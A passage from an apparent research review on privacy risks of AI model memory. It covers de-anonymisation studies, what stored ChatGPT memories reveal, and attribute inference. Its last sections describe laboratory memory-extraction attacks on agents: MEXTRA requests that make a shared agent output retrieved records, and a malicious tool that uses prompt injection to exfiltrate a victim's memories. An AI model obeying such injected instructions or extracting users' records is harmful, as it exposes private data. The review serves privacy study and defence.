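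Both figures are for an attack that wrongly links 10% of new users to someone else's account. This is a serious weakness for WildChat, where false matches would be about as common as correct ones if half the users were new. The attack did far better than random guessing, but an adversary would need other evidence before relying on any single match.

Pham and colleagues found that the attack became less successful as the gap between the old and new conversations grew, though it stayed well above chance. They also tried software that rewrites messages to remove identifying details and disguise the writer's style. This made little difference to the share of users the attack could link, probably because the software had to disguise all of a user's conversations, while the attacker needed to recognise only one.

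## What stored assistant memories reveal about their users

An adversary who has matched a set of memory records to a person can read what the assistant saved about that person. Some entries will record what the user said, and others will record what the assistant inferred, which may be wrong. The nurse in the earlier examples mentioned only that night shifts had ruined regular mealtimes. An assistant might store just that, or correctly infer that the user works on a ward, or wrongly infer that the user has an eating disorder. The adversary might not be able to tell which entries were inferred.

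### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Eighty regular ChatGPT users requested theirs and donated the files for research. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) analysed the saved memories in these files. The files log each use of ChatGPT's memory tool, so the researchers could see what the tool saved and which message prompted each entry. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 users.

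Only 84 of these entries, or 4%, followed a message that asked ChatGPT to save something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked, which OpenAI's rules allow if a detail may be useful later. The true share of requested entries may be a little higher, because the researchers identified requests by searching for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory". The phrases they list are all in English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages.

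The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify the entries using the GDPR's definitions of personal data and a list of mental states from psychology.

| What the entry contains | Share of entries | Share of people with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 28% | 91% |
| Data in the GDPR's specially protected categories | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological information | 52% | 97% |

The specially protected categories include health, religion, ethnicity and political opinions. Few entries fall into them, but the share of people affected matters more, because a thief can take all of a person's memories. Health was the most common category, and 35% of people had at least one entry about it. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save such details unless the user asks.

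The labels are approximate. Two of the researchers checked 100 entries and agreed with GPT-4o's legal labels only 74% of the time, so a small share such as 7% could be far from the true figure. They agreed with its psychological labels 93% of the time, but these cover a lot of harmless material. Nearly three quarters of the psychological entries recorded a desire, which can be any preference or goal. Others were more intimate, such as a note that the user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family.

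Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the memories are "directly grounded in user context". This figure is the average share of words in an entry that also appeared in the user's messages or in earlier memories. An entry could therefore score well even if it misrepresented the user or repeated a mistake from an earlier memory.

Another of their tests is more informative. GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from what the user had written:

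- 77% of entries stated or paraphrased something the user had written.
- 14% were logical inferences from it.
- 9% had weak support or none.

ChatGPT stored one weakly supported entry, that a user liked the band Nirvana, because the user had asked for similar bands. Some entries in the last group may still be accurate, since ChatGPT could have taken them from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not process.

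The sample was small, and nearly all the participants lived in the United States or Europe. Each had at least 100 conversations, so they probably used ChatGPT more than most people. The entries come from ChatGPT's list of saved facts, and the newer summaries may contain more. Dash and colleagues also estimated what would happen if ChatGPT saved something from every message. They trained other models to imitate how it writes memories, then ran them on messages whether or not ChatGPT had saved anything from them. The share of entries with personal data rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. There would also be many more entries, because only about one message in eleven had produced a memory in the conversations they studied.

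### Working out what the user never wrote

A language model can also infer facts that no record states. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) carried out the first comprehensive test of how well general-purpose models do this. In one example, GPT-4 named Melbourne based on a comment about getting stuck at a junction while waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers make there.

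For the main test, the researchers spent about 112 hours reading 520 Reddit profiles and noting what they could tell about each user's age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They then gave the posts to nine language models. The best model matched the researchers' answers for 85% of the attributes with its first guess and 95% within three guesses. It cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and was 240 times as fast. Nobody checked the answers with the Reddit users, so the scores measure how often a model agreed with a careful human reader.

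More recent studies have asked users to assess what an assistant says about them. For *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, Seki and Tahara (2026) recruited 15 paying ChatGPT users in Japan. Each participant asked ChatGPT to write a profile of them from past conversations, with stated facts and inferences listed separately, and then scored every item from 1 to 6. With the GPT-5.2 Thinking model, 76% of the items listed as facts and 72% of the inferences scored 5 or 6.

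Some basic facts scored surprisingly low. ChatGPT listed a current home for 12 people as something they had told it, but only seven of them gave the answer a high score. So a thief could go to the wrong address even if the entry looks like a plain statement of fact.

ChatGPT was also more willing to guess about some subjects than others. It declined to infer a place of origin for seven of the 15 people, but it always described their personality and values, even when it listed no stated facts about them. People may accept such descriptions too easily, because a vague account of someone's character is hard to reject. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) used a stricter test, giving three models 555 interviews with people who had also completed a standard personality questionnaire. They concluded that the models had only a limited ability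 to infer the questionnaire results. Newer models may do better, but a confident description of someone's personality is weak evidence of what that person is like.

### How much of a person survives in the store

A stolen memory store may contain only what the software saved, which can be much less than the full conversations. *MemAudit* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much about a user can be reconstructed from such a store. Its test, formerly called MEMPROBE, uses 50 simulated users with 31 hidden characteristics each, including skills, knowledge, past events and preferences, such as for blunt feedback.

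Each simulated user asked an assistant for help with 31 tasks, and each task touched on one of the user's characteristics without naming it. One user, for example, asked about paying off a loan early and insisted on keeping several months' expenses in reserve, which suggested a cautious attitude to money. A model then read the assistant's memory and tried to describe each hidden characteristic. Another model scored the descriptions from 0 for a miss to 1 for a full match.

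Three memory systems had average scores between 0.61 and 0.62, counting partial marks, when the model could read the whole store. Between 61% and 63% of characteristics scored at least 0.75. When the model could see only the five entries that the system's own search returned for each question, the average fell to between 0.47 and 0.54. Someone who copies the whole store can therefore learn more than someone who can only make the assistant search it.

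Preferences about how the assistant should respond were the easiest characteristics to recover, scoring about 0.77, but they would be of little use for blackmail. Past events scored only 0.42 to 0.45, because the stores often kept the event but lost what it had led to. These tests used invented people and a few research systems, so they do not show how much a thief could learn from ChatGPT or Claude. But Ma and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of good memory and encourage developers to aim for one, and if developers succeed, a stolen store will reveal more about its user.

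### How an assistant's replies draw out more

How much a memory store reveals has so far depended on what users say and what the software saves. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) found that an assistant that consults its memory also changes what users go on to say.

One experiment simulated 300 people, each based on a respondent to a US census survey. Every person had 24 attributes, such as age, income, citizenship and disability. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 played the people in 80 sessions with an assistant, which ran on one of four other models. After each session, the assistant's model added a summary to a record. The assistant could read this record during later sessions in only one of the experiment's two versions. Both versions kept a full record, so any difference in what the records revealed had to come from the conversations.

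After every fifth session, the assistant's model read the whole record and guessed all 24 attributes. Kaneko and colleagues define leakage after session s as

Leak(s) = (1/N) Σ_p Σ_a w_a · 1[ŷ_{p,a}(s) = y_{p,a}],

where N is the number of people, y is the true value of attribute a for person p, and ŷ is the guess. The term in brackets counts 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise, and an answer of "undetermined" counts as wrong. The weights w add up to 1 and give less influence to attributes that overlap, such as personal and household income. If all the weights were equal, 12 correct guesses out of 24 would give a leakage of 50%. Leakage is therefore a weighted form of recall.

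| Assistant's model | Leakage if the assistant could not read the record | Leakage if it could |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 55% | 60% |

The figures are for the end of the 80 sessions. Someone guessing without any record would also get some answers right, because six of the attributes have only two possible values. The difference between the columns, which averages six percentage points, is therefore more meaningful than the figures themselves. It generally grew as the sessions went on. Early on, the assistants with memory sometimes leaked less, because their sessions were shorter and the users wrote fewer words.

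A thief might also use a better model to read the records. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the guesses, average leakage rose to 59% without the record and 66% with it.

The extra leakage came from a feedback loop in which the assistant used stored details in its advice and users revealed more in response. In one simulated case, a user mentioned changing shifts, and the summary recorded it. In a later session, the assistant gave advice that assumed the user did shift work. The user confirmed this and added a new detail, which went into the next summary. A vague hint can thus become a definite fact without anyone trying to obtain it.

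When the assistant had memory, 38% of its replies included a personal detail from an earlier session. Users' opening messages were about equally revealing with and without memory. But after the assistant had replied, the share of messages that revealed the exact value of an attribute was 18.5% with memory and 12.1% without it.

The same loop can preserve a wrong guess when the assistant repeats it, the user doesn't correct it, and the software stores it again. Users often ignore a mistaken assumption if it doesn't affect the answer they need. In the simulation, they corrected 31% of the wrong values that the assistant carried forward. The summaries recorded 45% of these values again, although the instructions were to include only what the user had said. A third of the wrong values reappeared as guesses at the next test. Such errors were uncommon, occurring in about 3% of replies.

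To test whether the loop strengthens itself, the researchers continued the conversations for ten more sessions and removed every mention of certain attributes from the assistant's replies. Users then revealed 37 exact values for the first time per 1,000 removed attributes, compared with 58 per 1,000 attributes they left alone. If each mention had influenced only the user's next message, the difference would have been about 9 instead of 21. An assistant's remark can therefore affect what the user reveals several sessions later.

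### Refusals, and a test with eight people

Refusing to discuss a subject can also reveal information about a user. The researchers also ran a version in which software stopped the simulated users from stating their attributes. When the assistant mentioned health insurance, users without it refused to discuss the subject 21% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had it. After a refusal, the model guessed "uninsured" more often. Its accuracy rose from 27% to 41% for users without insurance but fell from 90% to 71% for users with it. Citizenship, disability, unemployment and low income showed the same pattern.

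A refusal can therefore expose a sensitive fact about a user or falsely suggest that one applies to them. However, Claude decided when the simulated users refused, and real people may be sensitive about different subjects.

Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight people, who each held 30 sessions with an assistant about their own lives. The researchers asked them not to state any of eight attributes, including age, occupation and home state, and switched the assistant's access to its memory on or off every five sessions. By the end, the model had correctly inferred between three and six of the eight attributes for each person. Across the group, it first inferred 31 attributes correctly in sessions with memory and seven in sessions without. For seven of the participants, the model correctly inferred at least one attribute that they did not remember stating.

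The participants left 80% of the assistant's mentions uncorrected, much as the simulated users did. Eight people are too few to estimate the size of the effect in the population, but all eight showed it in the same direction.

### Telling the assistant not to mention personal attributes

Because the loop depends on the assistant's replies, Kaneko and colleagues tried instructing the assistant not to state, assume or ask to confirm the user's personal attributes unless the user raised them first. The assistant could still use what the user had previously asked for, tried or preferred. The table gives averages for Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4-Flash. A separate model rated helpfulness and coherence from 1 to 5, where coherence meant how well a reply took account of earlier sessions.

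| Version | Leakage | Replies that mention an attribute | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to memory | 53% | 31% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory | 58% | 54% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Memory with the instruction | 53% | 12% | 4.3 | 4.2 |

The instruction brought leakage back to the level seen without memory and kept most of the improvement in quality. Tools that rewrite messages or summaries to remove personal details reduced leakage further but lost most of the gain in coherence.

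Developers could easily add this instruction today, but it removes only the additional leakage that memory causes. Someone who obtained the record could still infer about half of the attributes. The instruction worked less well in one of the tests with a stronger reader. When the model Kimi K3 read the Qwen records, leakage was 58% with the instruction, compared with 62% for ordinary memory and 53% for no memory.

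Retrieving fewer records may also reduce leakage. In a separate set of simulations, memory raised leakage by 8 to 11 points when the assistant was given every summary, but by 3 to 6 points when it was given only the five most relevant to each message.

### How stated facts and guesses can harm people

Facts that users stated themselves are usually the most useful to an adversary because they are the most likely to be true. In one entry that Dash and colleagues examined, the assistant had recorded in Italian that the user had rheumatoid arthritis. An insurer could use this to raise the user's premium, and a blackmailer could use it as written. The user can at least find the entry on the memory page and delete it, although other copies may remain.

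A correct inference can be just as damaging, and the user has less chance to prevent it. The fact may not appear in any single entry, so there is nothing obvious to delete. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Park and colleagues (2026) built a tool that read the exported ChatGPT histories of 18 users in the United States and showed them what a language model could infer about them. Each person rated about 12 inferences, half of which they had chosen themselves and half of which the tool had selected because it ranked them as the most sensitive. One woman said "Oh, my God, it knows" when she found an inference that she might be socially isolated.

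Participants rated their comfort at 4.0 out of 5 on average and reported more interest than distress, though 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, which averaged 1.7, compared with 3.2 for those that were intrusive but expected. Many of the objections were about how the system could have inferred something from conversations about other topics.

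Participants called 166 of the 215 inferences (77%) accurate. They were uncomfortable with only 15 of these, but with 22 of the roughly 34 they considered wrong. Accurate inferences can still expose secrets, and the 15 included one about a person's legal records and gender identity and another about unpublished research.

Some mistakes in stored memories came from treating everything in a chat as information about the user. The assistant attributed a detail in a pasted job description to the person applying for the job, and it recorded another person's single request as a habit. Some details came from someone else who used the same account. An employer or insurer who relied on such an error could treat the user unfairly, and the user might never find out why. Correcting the assistant can also mean disclosing more information, since a person who rejects a wrong guess about their income may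 have to say something about the real figure.

The participants' comfort depended heavily on who would use the inferences. Average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 for the AI company improving its conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools acting on the user's behalf. The sample was young and familiar with AI, and the tool's inferences may differ from those ChatGPT makes internally. Still, a larger survey found a similar pattern. According to *PrivacySIM* (2026), Tran and colleagues asked 300 ChatGPT users in the United States when it would be appropriate to share chat histories, and their answers varied sharply with the recipient and the purpose. Anonymising the chats made sharing more acceptable but did not fully overcome objections to the recipient or purpose.

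## How far the location findings apply to years of assistant records

The phone location studies covered periods of one day to fifteen months, while an assistant may keep records for much longer. A longer record gives an adversary more to read about a person whose name they already know. It can also help them find the name, but only if the person's behaviour stays similar over time. Someone who went to random places every day would leave a unique trace each month, yet nobody could tell that the traces for January and June came from the same person.

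### How long habits stay recognisable

Most attacks on location data and film ratings compare two records of the same events, such as a post and a phone call from the same hour. The review *Anonymization* contrasts these with profiling attacks, which look for habits that show up in records from different periods. A profiling attack could use what someone did last month to find them in data from last year.

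Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, tried this on 35 weeks of calls and texts by 43,606 customers of a mobile operator. The records showed when people contacted each other and for how long, but not where they were. The attacker had one week of a person's records and looked for the same person in earlier data, where everyone had a different code. A neural network turned each person's week into a list of numbers. It had been trained to make lists from the same person similar and lists from different people dissimilar. The attacker then chose the person in the earlier data whose list was most similar to the target's.

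| What the attacker's week of records covers | Correct after 1 week | Correct after 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own calls and texts | 15% | 6% |
| Those of the person and their contacts | 52% | 24% |

Accuracy dipped in weeks with a national holiday, which suggests that the network had learned people's weekly routines. It rose from 52% when the attacker had one week of records to 66% with 16 weeks. Most of this gain came in the first eight weeks, and beyond 16 weeks accuracy fell slightly. Creţu and colleagues think that small changes in behaviour make distant weeks less useful. Their simple method made a separate guess for each week and took the most common answer, and a better one might get more out of a long record.

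Location habits are easier to recognise. Tournier and de Montjoye's *Expanding the attack surface* (2022) used antenna and hour records from half a million people. Given five weeks of a person's movements, their program found the same person in the previous ten weeks of data 79% of the time. It also estimated the probability that each match was correct, and about 5% of the matches it rated above 95% were wrong. The error rate stayed that low even when many of the targets had no record in the data, which can greatly reduce an attacker's precision.

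The same program identified 65% of 85,000 customers of Instacart, a grocery delivery service, from what they usually bought. These customers placed only about one order every two weeks, while the phone users produced about 50 location points a week. An assistant that someone consults a few times a month might therefore collect enough for a recognisable profile.

In both experiments, the attacker's information was the same kind as the data under attack. Tournier and de Montjoye expect their method to work with other sources, such as social media posts, but for ethical and legal reasons they did not try to identify anyone that way.

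Neither study shows how accurately people can be identified after several years. In the location data, accuracy fell by about 0.9 percentage points for each week between the two sets of records, over gaps of up to nine weeks. If it kept falling at that rate, about 30% of people would still be identifiable after a year. In the call data, accuracy fell by about 1.7 points a week, which would bring it to zero in about seven months. Habits probably don't change at a steady rate, since a person may keep the same job for a decade and then change job, home and friends within a month.

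In a more recent study covering a full year, *Temporal fingerprints for identity matching across fully encrypted domains*, Somin, Erhardt and colleagues (2025) matched accounts by when they were active, without using what people wrote or whom they dealt with. People tend to act in bursts separated by long gaps, and the pattern differs from person to person. The method correctly identified 35% of profiles after 52 weeks.

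Timing alone works less well for identifying someone in a large group. Somin and colleagues also matched identities across 500 marketplaces with more than 250,000 daily traders. A correct pair of accounts looked more alike than an incorrect pair 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At that rate, an average of about 2,200 wrong candidates out of 10,000 would look more likely than the right one.

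An assistant's chat history contains the same kind of timing information, and encrypting the messages does not hide when the user sent them. The attack would not work on a list of saved facts without times.

### Purchases, apps and websites

Longer records can also identify people when the individual entries are vague. De Montjoye and colleagues blurred card payment data until each purchase showed only a 15-day period, a group of 350 neighbouring shops and a rough price. Four purchases then singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten singled out more than 80%. An assistant's memories are often this vague. Millions of people fit "Went to Italy in spring", but few of them will also fit nine other equally vague remarks.

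Unusual apps identify people much better than common ones, as rare films did in the Netflix data. *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage* (Sekara, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2021) studied a year of app use by 3.5 million people in 33 countries. Four apps chosen at random from a person's phone were enough to single out 22% of people, while four chosen for low popularity singled out 91%. Sekara and colleagues consider neither case realistic and treat the higher figure as an upper bound.

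Their data also shows that a full year of app use was more distinctive than a single month. People used an average of 23 apps in a month but 76 over the year, because they kept dropping some and trying others. With that turnover, though, an adversary who knew only this month's apps would find many of them missing from last year's list.

Website visits show the same conflict between what is distinctive and what lasts. *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* (Oliveira, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined a month of browsing by 2,148 people in Germany. Most people could be singled out by the two sites they visited least, but they may never return to such sites. The four sites they visited most singled out 95% of people and are more likely to reflect a habit. However, 2,148 people is a very small group to single someone out from, and the researchers compared only neighbouring periods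 of a few hours each and make no claim about whether these patterns last for months or years.

Unique records are also much more common than records that an adversary can recognise later. *Replication*, which repeated an older browsing study with about 52,000 Firefox users, found that 99% of browsing profiles were unique. The researchers collected two weeks of data, with a week's gap between them. Among users who had visited at least 50 sites, they could match only about half across the two weeks. The rate rose to over 80% for those who had visited at least 150, according to Help Net Security's *Confirmed*. People who use an assistant every day may likewise be easier to recognise than those who use one less often.

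### How many facts it takes to single out one person

Privacy researchers often measure identifying facts in bits. A fact that is true of a share p of the population provides

−log₂ p

bits, so each bit halves the number of people who could be the right one. Singling out one person among 8 billion takes about 33 bits, because 8 billion halved 33 times is about one. Suppose an assistant's memory shows that its user is a glassmaker, lives in a town of 50,000 people and has a birthday on 14 March. Suppose also that one person in 1,000 worldwide is a glassmaker.

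| Fact | Bits | People who still fit, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the town | 17.3 | 50,000 |
| Is a glassmaker | 10.0 | 50 |
| Has a birthday on 14 March | 8.5 | 0.14 |

The total is 35.8 bits, slightly more than needed. The last figure is below one because it is an average for people picked at random, and most towns of this size would have no such person. Since this user does exist, the chance that anyone else in the town also fits is about one in eight.

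This sum works only if the facts are independent, as Cook (2017) explains in *Quantifying the information content of personal data*. The digital rights group EFF gives a simple case where they are not. A star sign provides 3.6 bits on its own but adds nothing for someone who already knows the birthday. For two facts a and b, the correct total is

−log₂ P(a) − log₂ P(b | a),

where P(b | a) is the share of people with fact a who also have fact b.

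If the town has a large glassworks and one resident in 25 is a glassmaker, the job provides only 4.6 bits to someone who already knows the town. It still fits 2,000 people, and five or six of them will have the right birthday. The total falls to 30.4 bits, which is not enough to identify one person. Dependence between town and job can also help the adversary. If the town had only three glassmakers, the job would provide about 14 bits instead of 10.

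Much of what an assistant saves overlaps in this way. Notes about night shifts, uniforms, ward rotas and sore feet all suggest that the user is a nurse, so the fourth note adds little to the first three. A memory with 200 entries may contain far fewer than 200 useful clues. Over several years, the additions most useful to an attacker are likely to be facts about new subjects, such as a house move, an unusual hobby or a court case.

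### How identification weakens in larger crowds

Thirty-three bits would not reliably identify people even if every fact were independent. They allow about 8.6 billion different profiles, but if 8 billion people each received one at random, only about 39% would have a profile to themselves. In practice, some profiles are also far more common than others. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, worked out how much this affects identification.

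They measure an attack by its correctness, the share of people it identifies correctly. For an attacker who knows a fixed set of facts about each person,

κ = (1/n) Σ 1/|S(x)|,

where n is the number of people and S(x) is the group that shares person x's facts. The attacker has to guess within each group. If three people in a crowd of five share the same facts and the other two are unique, correctness is (⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓ + 1 + 1)/5, or 60%.

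The scaling law predicts κ for a large crowd from results in smaller ones. It uses two numbers, the average information in bits and a measure of how many people have rare profiles. For example, if an attack identifies 99% of 100 people and 80% of 1,000, the law predicts it will identify about 21% of 10,000.

Rare profiles make correctness fall more gradually as the crowd grows, because people with very rare profiles stand out even in a huge crowd, while those with common profiles are hard to identify even in a small one. With an average of 40 bits per person, an attack on the whole world population could identify from 45% to 99% of people, depending on this second number. In tests on 400 datasets, a rule based on bits alone had a typical error about ten times that of the full model.

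Rocher and colleagues used the law to compare several existing methods. They predict that facial recognition from a single photograph could find the right person among 7.5 billion people 62% of the time. By contrast, the version of Creţu and colleagues' attack that uses only a person's own calls becomes much less accurate once there are more than 100 to 1,000 candidates. A method that recognises authors by writing style does too.

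The exact worldwide figures are very uncertain. For methods based on machine learning, the law's typical error was about 10 percentage points when predicting results for a crowd ten times larger than the one measured, and about 23 points for a crowd 1,000 times larger. The facial recognition forecast extrapolates from one million faces to more than 7,000 times as many.

The forecast for authors also rests on an older method that researchers had tested on 500 people. Lermen and colleagues used language models that could draw on facts in the text as well as its style, and their recall fell much more slowly as the number of candidates grew. An assistant's memory contains many such facts, so the newer result is probably the better guide.

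### Comparing assistant records with location records

Assistant records have several of the properties that make location data identifying. They cover many subjects, including work, health, family and travel, so two people who match on one will often differ on another. They also reflect habits, since someone who plans meals or writes code with an assistant this year may well do so next year. They are easier to interpret than location data, because a person or a language model can understand "works night shifts at a hospital" without further data, while an antenna number is meaningless without a map.

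However, researchers have tested only part of this on data from assistants.

| Finding | Evidence from assistants | Evidence from other data |
|---|---|---|
| Stored records contain sensitive facts | Saved memories of 65 ChatGPT users | Search logs |
| Nameless text can lead to its author | Small tests on chats, with mixed results | Forum posts and AI-led interviews |
| People stay recognisable over time | Linking chats became harder as the gap grew, but stayed above chance | Calls, locations and purchases over weeks or months; forum posts and activity times over about a year |
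| A few facts single out most people | No direct measurement | Locations, purchases, apps and websites |
| Several years of records identify people better than several months | No direct measurement | No direct measurement |

The last row will stay empty for a while, because ChatGPT has had memory only since April 2024. Kaneko and colleagues' simulation of 80 sessions suggests that an assistant's records reveal more as they grow, but the people were invented and their lives did not change as real people's do.

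The biggest difference from location data is that an assistant's records usually belong to a known account. A thief who takes over the account already knows whose memories they are, and so does the company that runs the assistant, so the results on unicity hardly matter for them. The results apply to records separated from the account, such as transcripts released for research or a copied database that contains only ID numbers.

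Assistant records also contain wrong guesses about users, such as that someone likes heavy metal. Antenna logs may be imprecise, but they don't contain this kind of error. If each stored fact had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, ten facts would all be right only 35% of the time. An adversary who required a perfect match would therefore miss most people, and would miss more with longer records. An attack that tolerates a few wrong facts, as Narayanan and Shmatikov's did with film ratings, would be affected much less.

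Some of the facts in the store may also be about someone else. A phone usually travels with its owner, but people ask assistants about a parent's diagnosis, a friend's divorce or a child's school, and some households share one account. A program that treated all of these facts as describing one user might search for a person who does not exist. A careful reader could use them as evidence of who the user is, as the AOL reporters did when they noticed several searches for people with the surname Arnold. The friend or parent may be easy to identify too, even if they never used the assistant.

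An assistant may keep only part of what a user has told it over several years. In the study of 65 ChatGPT users, few messages led to a saved memory. OpenAI's newer system also rewrites old entries. A short, current profile might reveal little about where someone lived three years ago, but a searchable archive of old chats would still contain the address and the conversations about moving.

Old records also keep some of their value for a thief who already knows the user's name. The user's bank may still accept a former address as an answer to a security question, even though the address is no longer useful to a burglar. A past diagnosis or conviction can be used for blackmail decades later.

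## Laboratory tests of extracting records from agent memory

An adversary without the user's login has to extract the records through the assistant. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how much can be extracted this way. They mostly used their own agents, filled with known records, so they could count exactly what came out. The tests assume very different attackers, some of whom could not reach a consumer assistant's memory.

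### An ordinary user of a shared memory

In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested an attack by an ordinary user of a shared agent. The attack, MEXTRA, requires an agent that keeps all its users' past requests in one store and retrieves a few as examples for each new task. The attacker asks the agent to output those examples instead of asking for help with a task.

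The researchers tried this on two agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, each with 200 stored records. One agent helps clinicians search health records and the other shops online. Thirty requests extracted 50 stored records (25%) from the health agent and 26 (13%) from the shopping agent. Each request could be tried up to three times, so the attacker may have needed as many as 90 messages.

The agents rarely held back what they had retrieved. In the health agent, 83% of the requests returned every retrieved record, and in the shopping agent 87% did. The main limit was how many different records the requests brought up. For n requests to an agent that retrieves k records at a time,

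|V₁ ∪ V₂ ∪ … ∪ Vₙ| ≤ n × k,

where Vⱼ is the set of records the attacker gets from request j, and the left side counts each record only once. The health agent retrieves four records at a time, so 30 requests could have yielded 120. They brought up only 55 different ones, because the same records kept coming back, and the attacker got 50 of these.

The retrieval rule made a large difference. The health agent normally looks for past requests with similar wording, measured by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Wang and colleagues compared this with a version that matches on meaning.

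| Records in the health agent's store | Extracted, matching on wording | Extracted, matching on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31 (62%) | 14 (28%) |
| 200 | 50 (25%) | 20 (10%) |
| 500 | 59 (12%) | 24 (5%) |

A likely reason is that the attacker's requests all asked for the same thing in different words. A retrieval rule based on wording treats them as different and retrieves different records, while one based on meaning treats them as nearly identical. Attackers who had worked out the rule partly overcame this. With 50 requests, they got 49 records from the shopping agent instead of 32.

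As the store grew, the attacker got more records but a smaller share of the total, so thirty requests would expose only a small part of an archive built up over years. Short lists are more vulnerable. Researchers analysed the saved memories of 65 ChatGPT users and found an average of about 32 entries each, fewer than in the smallest store in the table. An assistant that puts its whole memory into every conversation has no retrieval limit to protect it.

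### What memory isolation stops

MEXTRA works only if one user's request can retrieve another user's records. Memory isolation prevents this by keeping each user's store inaccessible to every other user. Lin and colleagues express the requirement as

R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)},

where R is the set of records that the software retrieves from memory M when user π makes request q, and scope(m) is the set of users allowed to read record m. If this always holds, an attacker with an ordinary account can extract only their own records, however they word the request.

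The agents in the MEXTRA tests did not isolate users' records from one another. Wang and colleagues expected isolation to limit the attack but left it for future work because agent frameworks had no standard way to add it. Lin and colleagues describe a later study, *MemLeak*, that tested three forms of isolation with invented users: dividing the store, filtering records by owner during the search, and checking each record's owner before the model receives it. Each one alone blocked the leak between users.

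Isolation can still fail if one way of reaching records skips the check. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a service in which several groups of agents worked for the same customer. When an agent requested a record by its ID number, the software checked the customer but not the agent's group, so agents could read records meant for other groups. The search function did filter by group, but about 44% of the searches that should have found nothing still returned the record. After the developers fixed the ID lookup, the service was retested on 31 May 2026 and refused all 36 requests from agents without permission and allowed all 36 from agents with it.

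Summaries can cause the same problem. In a memory system described in *Entity-Collision* (2026), software turned one user's note about a meeting into a separate fact and stored it without an owner. The system shared records that had no owner, so other agents could read who was meeting whom and where. The developers found the bug before it exposed any outside user's data, and fixed it by copying the owner's label from the original note. Assistants that write summaries in the background need to do the same for every new record they create.

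### An attacker who runs a tool

Isolation controls which records enter the model's input, but not where the model sends them. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats retrieval and disclosure as separate stages, since an agent can use a record without revealing it. In the paper's controlled tests, almost all of the retrieved memory records leaked. Leakage through tools varied much more, depending on what the attacker could see and which company's model the agent used. Poorly targeted requests also extracted far less.

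In *Isolated but Exposed*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an attack in which the attacker runs a tool that the victim's assistant uses, such as a weather service. Assistants routinely include retrieved memories in their requests to tools, as in the earlier dentist example. The attacker's tool uses prompt injection to make the assistant send many more records than the task needs. The attack never breaks the isolation rule, because the assistant retrieves the victim's own records on the victim's behalf.

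The attack also requires the victim to use the tool at least once and the assistant to retrieve memories automatically, without a separate step that the user can see. The tool can be harmless when people install it, since its developer can change how it behaves later.

The researchers filled a store with 200 records from a public collection of conversations between patients and doctors. These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini:

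| Times the victim used the tool | What the victim did next | Records extracted |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Nothing further needed | 80.0% |
| 20 | Kept chatting in the same conversations | 47.0% |
| 5 | Kept chatting in the same conversations | 25.0% |
| 1 | Kept chatting in the same conversation | 14.0% |
| 1 | Asked 200 routine questions in new conversations | 76.5% |

Gao and colleagues call the first case "unlimited", by which they mean 200 uses. That many is plausible for a search tool but not for a rarely used one. In the last case, the tool got an entry into the victim's long-term memory, and the assistant resumed the attack when it later retrieved that entry. The victim's questions were on a topic similar to the entry's. When they were less similar, the share of records extracted fell to 42.0%.

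With 200 uses, the attack also extracted 75.5% of records from an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 69.0% from one running on a DeepSeek model. It extracted 80.0% from the GPT-5-mini agent, but this fell to 55.0% with a memory system that decides when to retrieve records and summarises them. The attack extracted about 60% when the agent retrieved two records at a time and 90.5% when it retrieved six.

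The victim might notice that something was wrong, because the agent answered the user's actual question properly only 61.5% of the time in the 200-use test. This rose to 80.0% in the 20-use test, so the slower attack would also be harder to spot.

If a tool requires users to log in, the access details that the assistant sends can also include the user's identity. Gao and colleagues point out that the attacker could then link each stolen record to the right person.

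### Attacks on a single detail

In *SPORE*, published in April, Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026) try to recover one personal detail already in the model's input. Their attack is unrelated to the one by Gao and colleagues, which is also called SPORE. The attacker must be able to send the model a request while the detail is in the input, but does not search a memory store or need to run a tool.

The test used 560 items in seven categories, including bank account numbers, phone passwords and home addresses. The researchers also adapted MEXTRA to the same task.

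| Model | April attack, first try | April attack, within five tries | MEXTRA, first try | MEXTRA, within five tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 94% | 20% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61% | 90% | 1% | 5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 35% | 63% | 3% | 12% |

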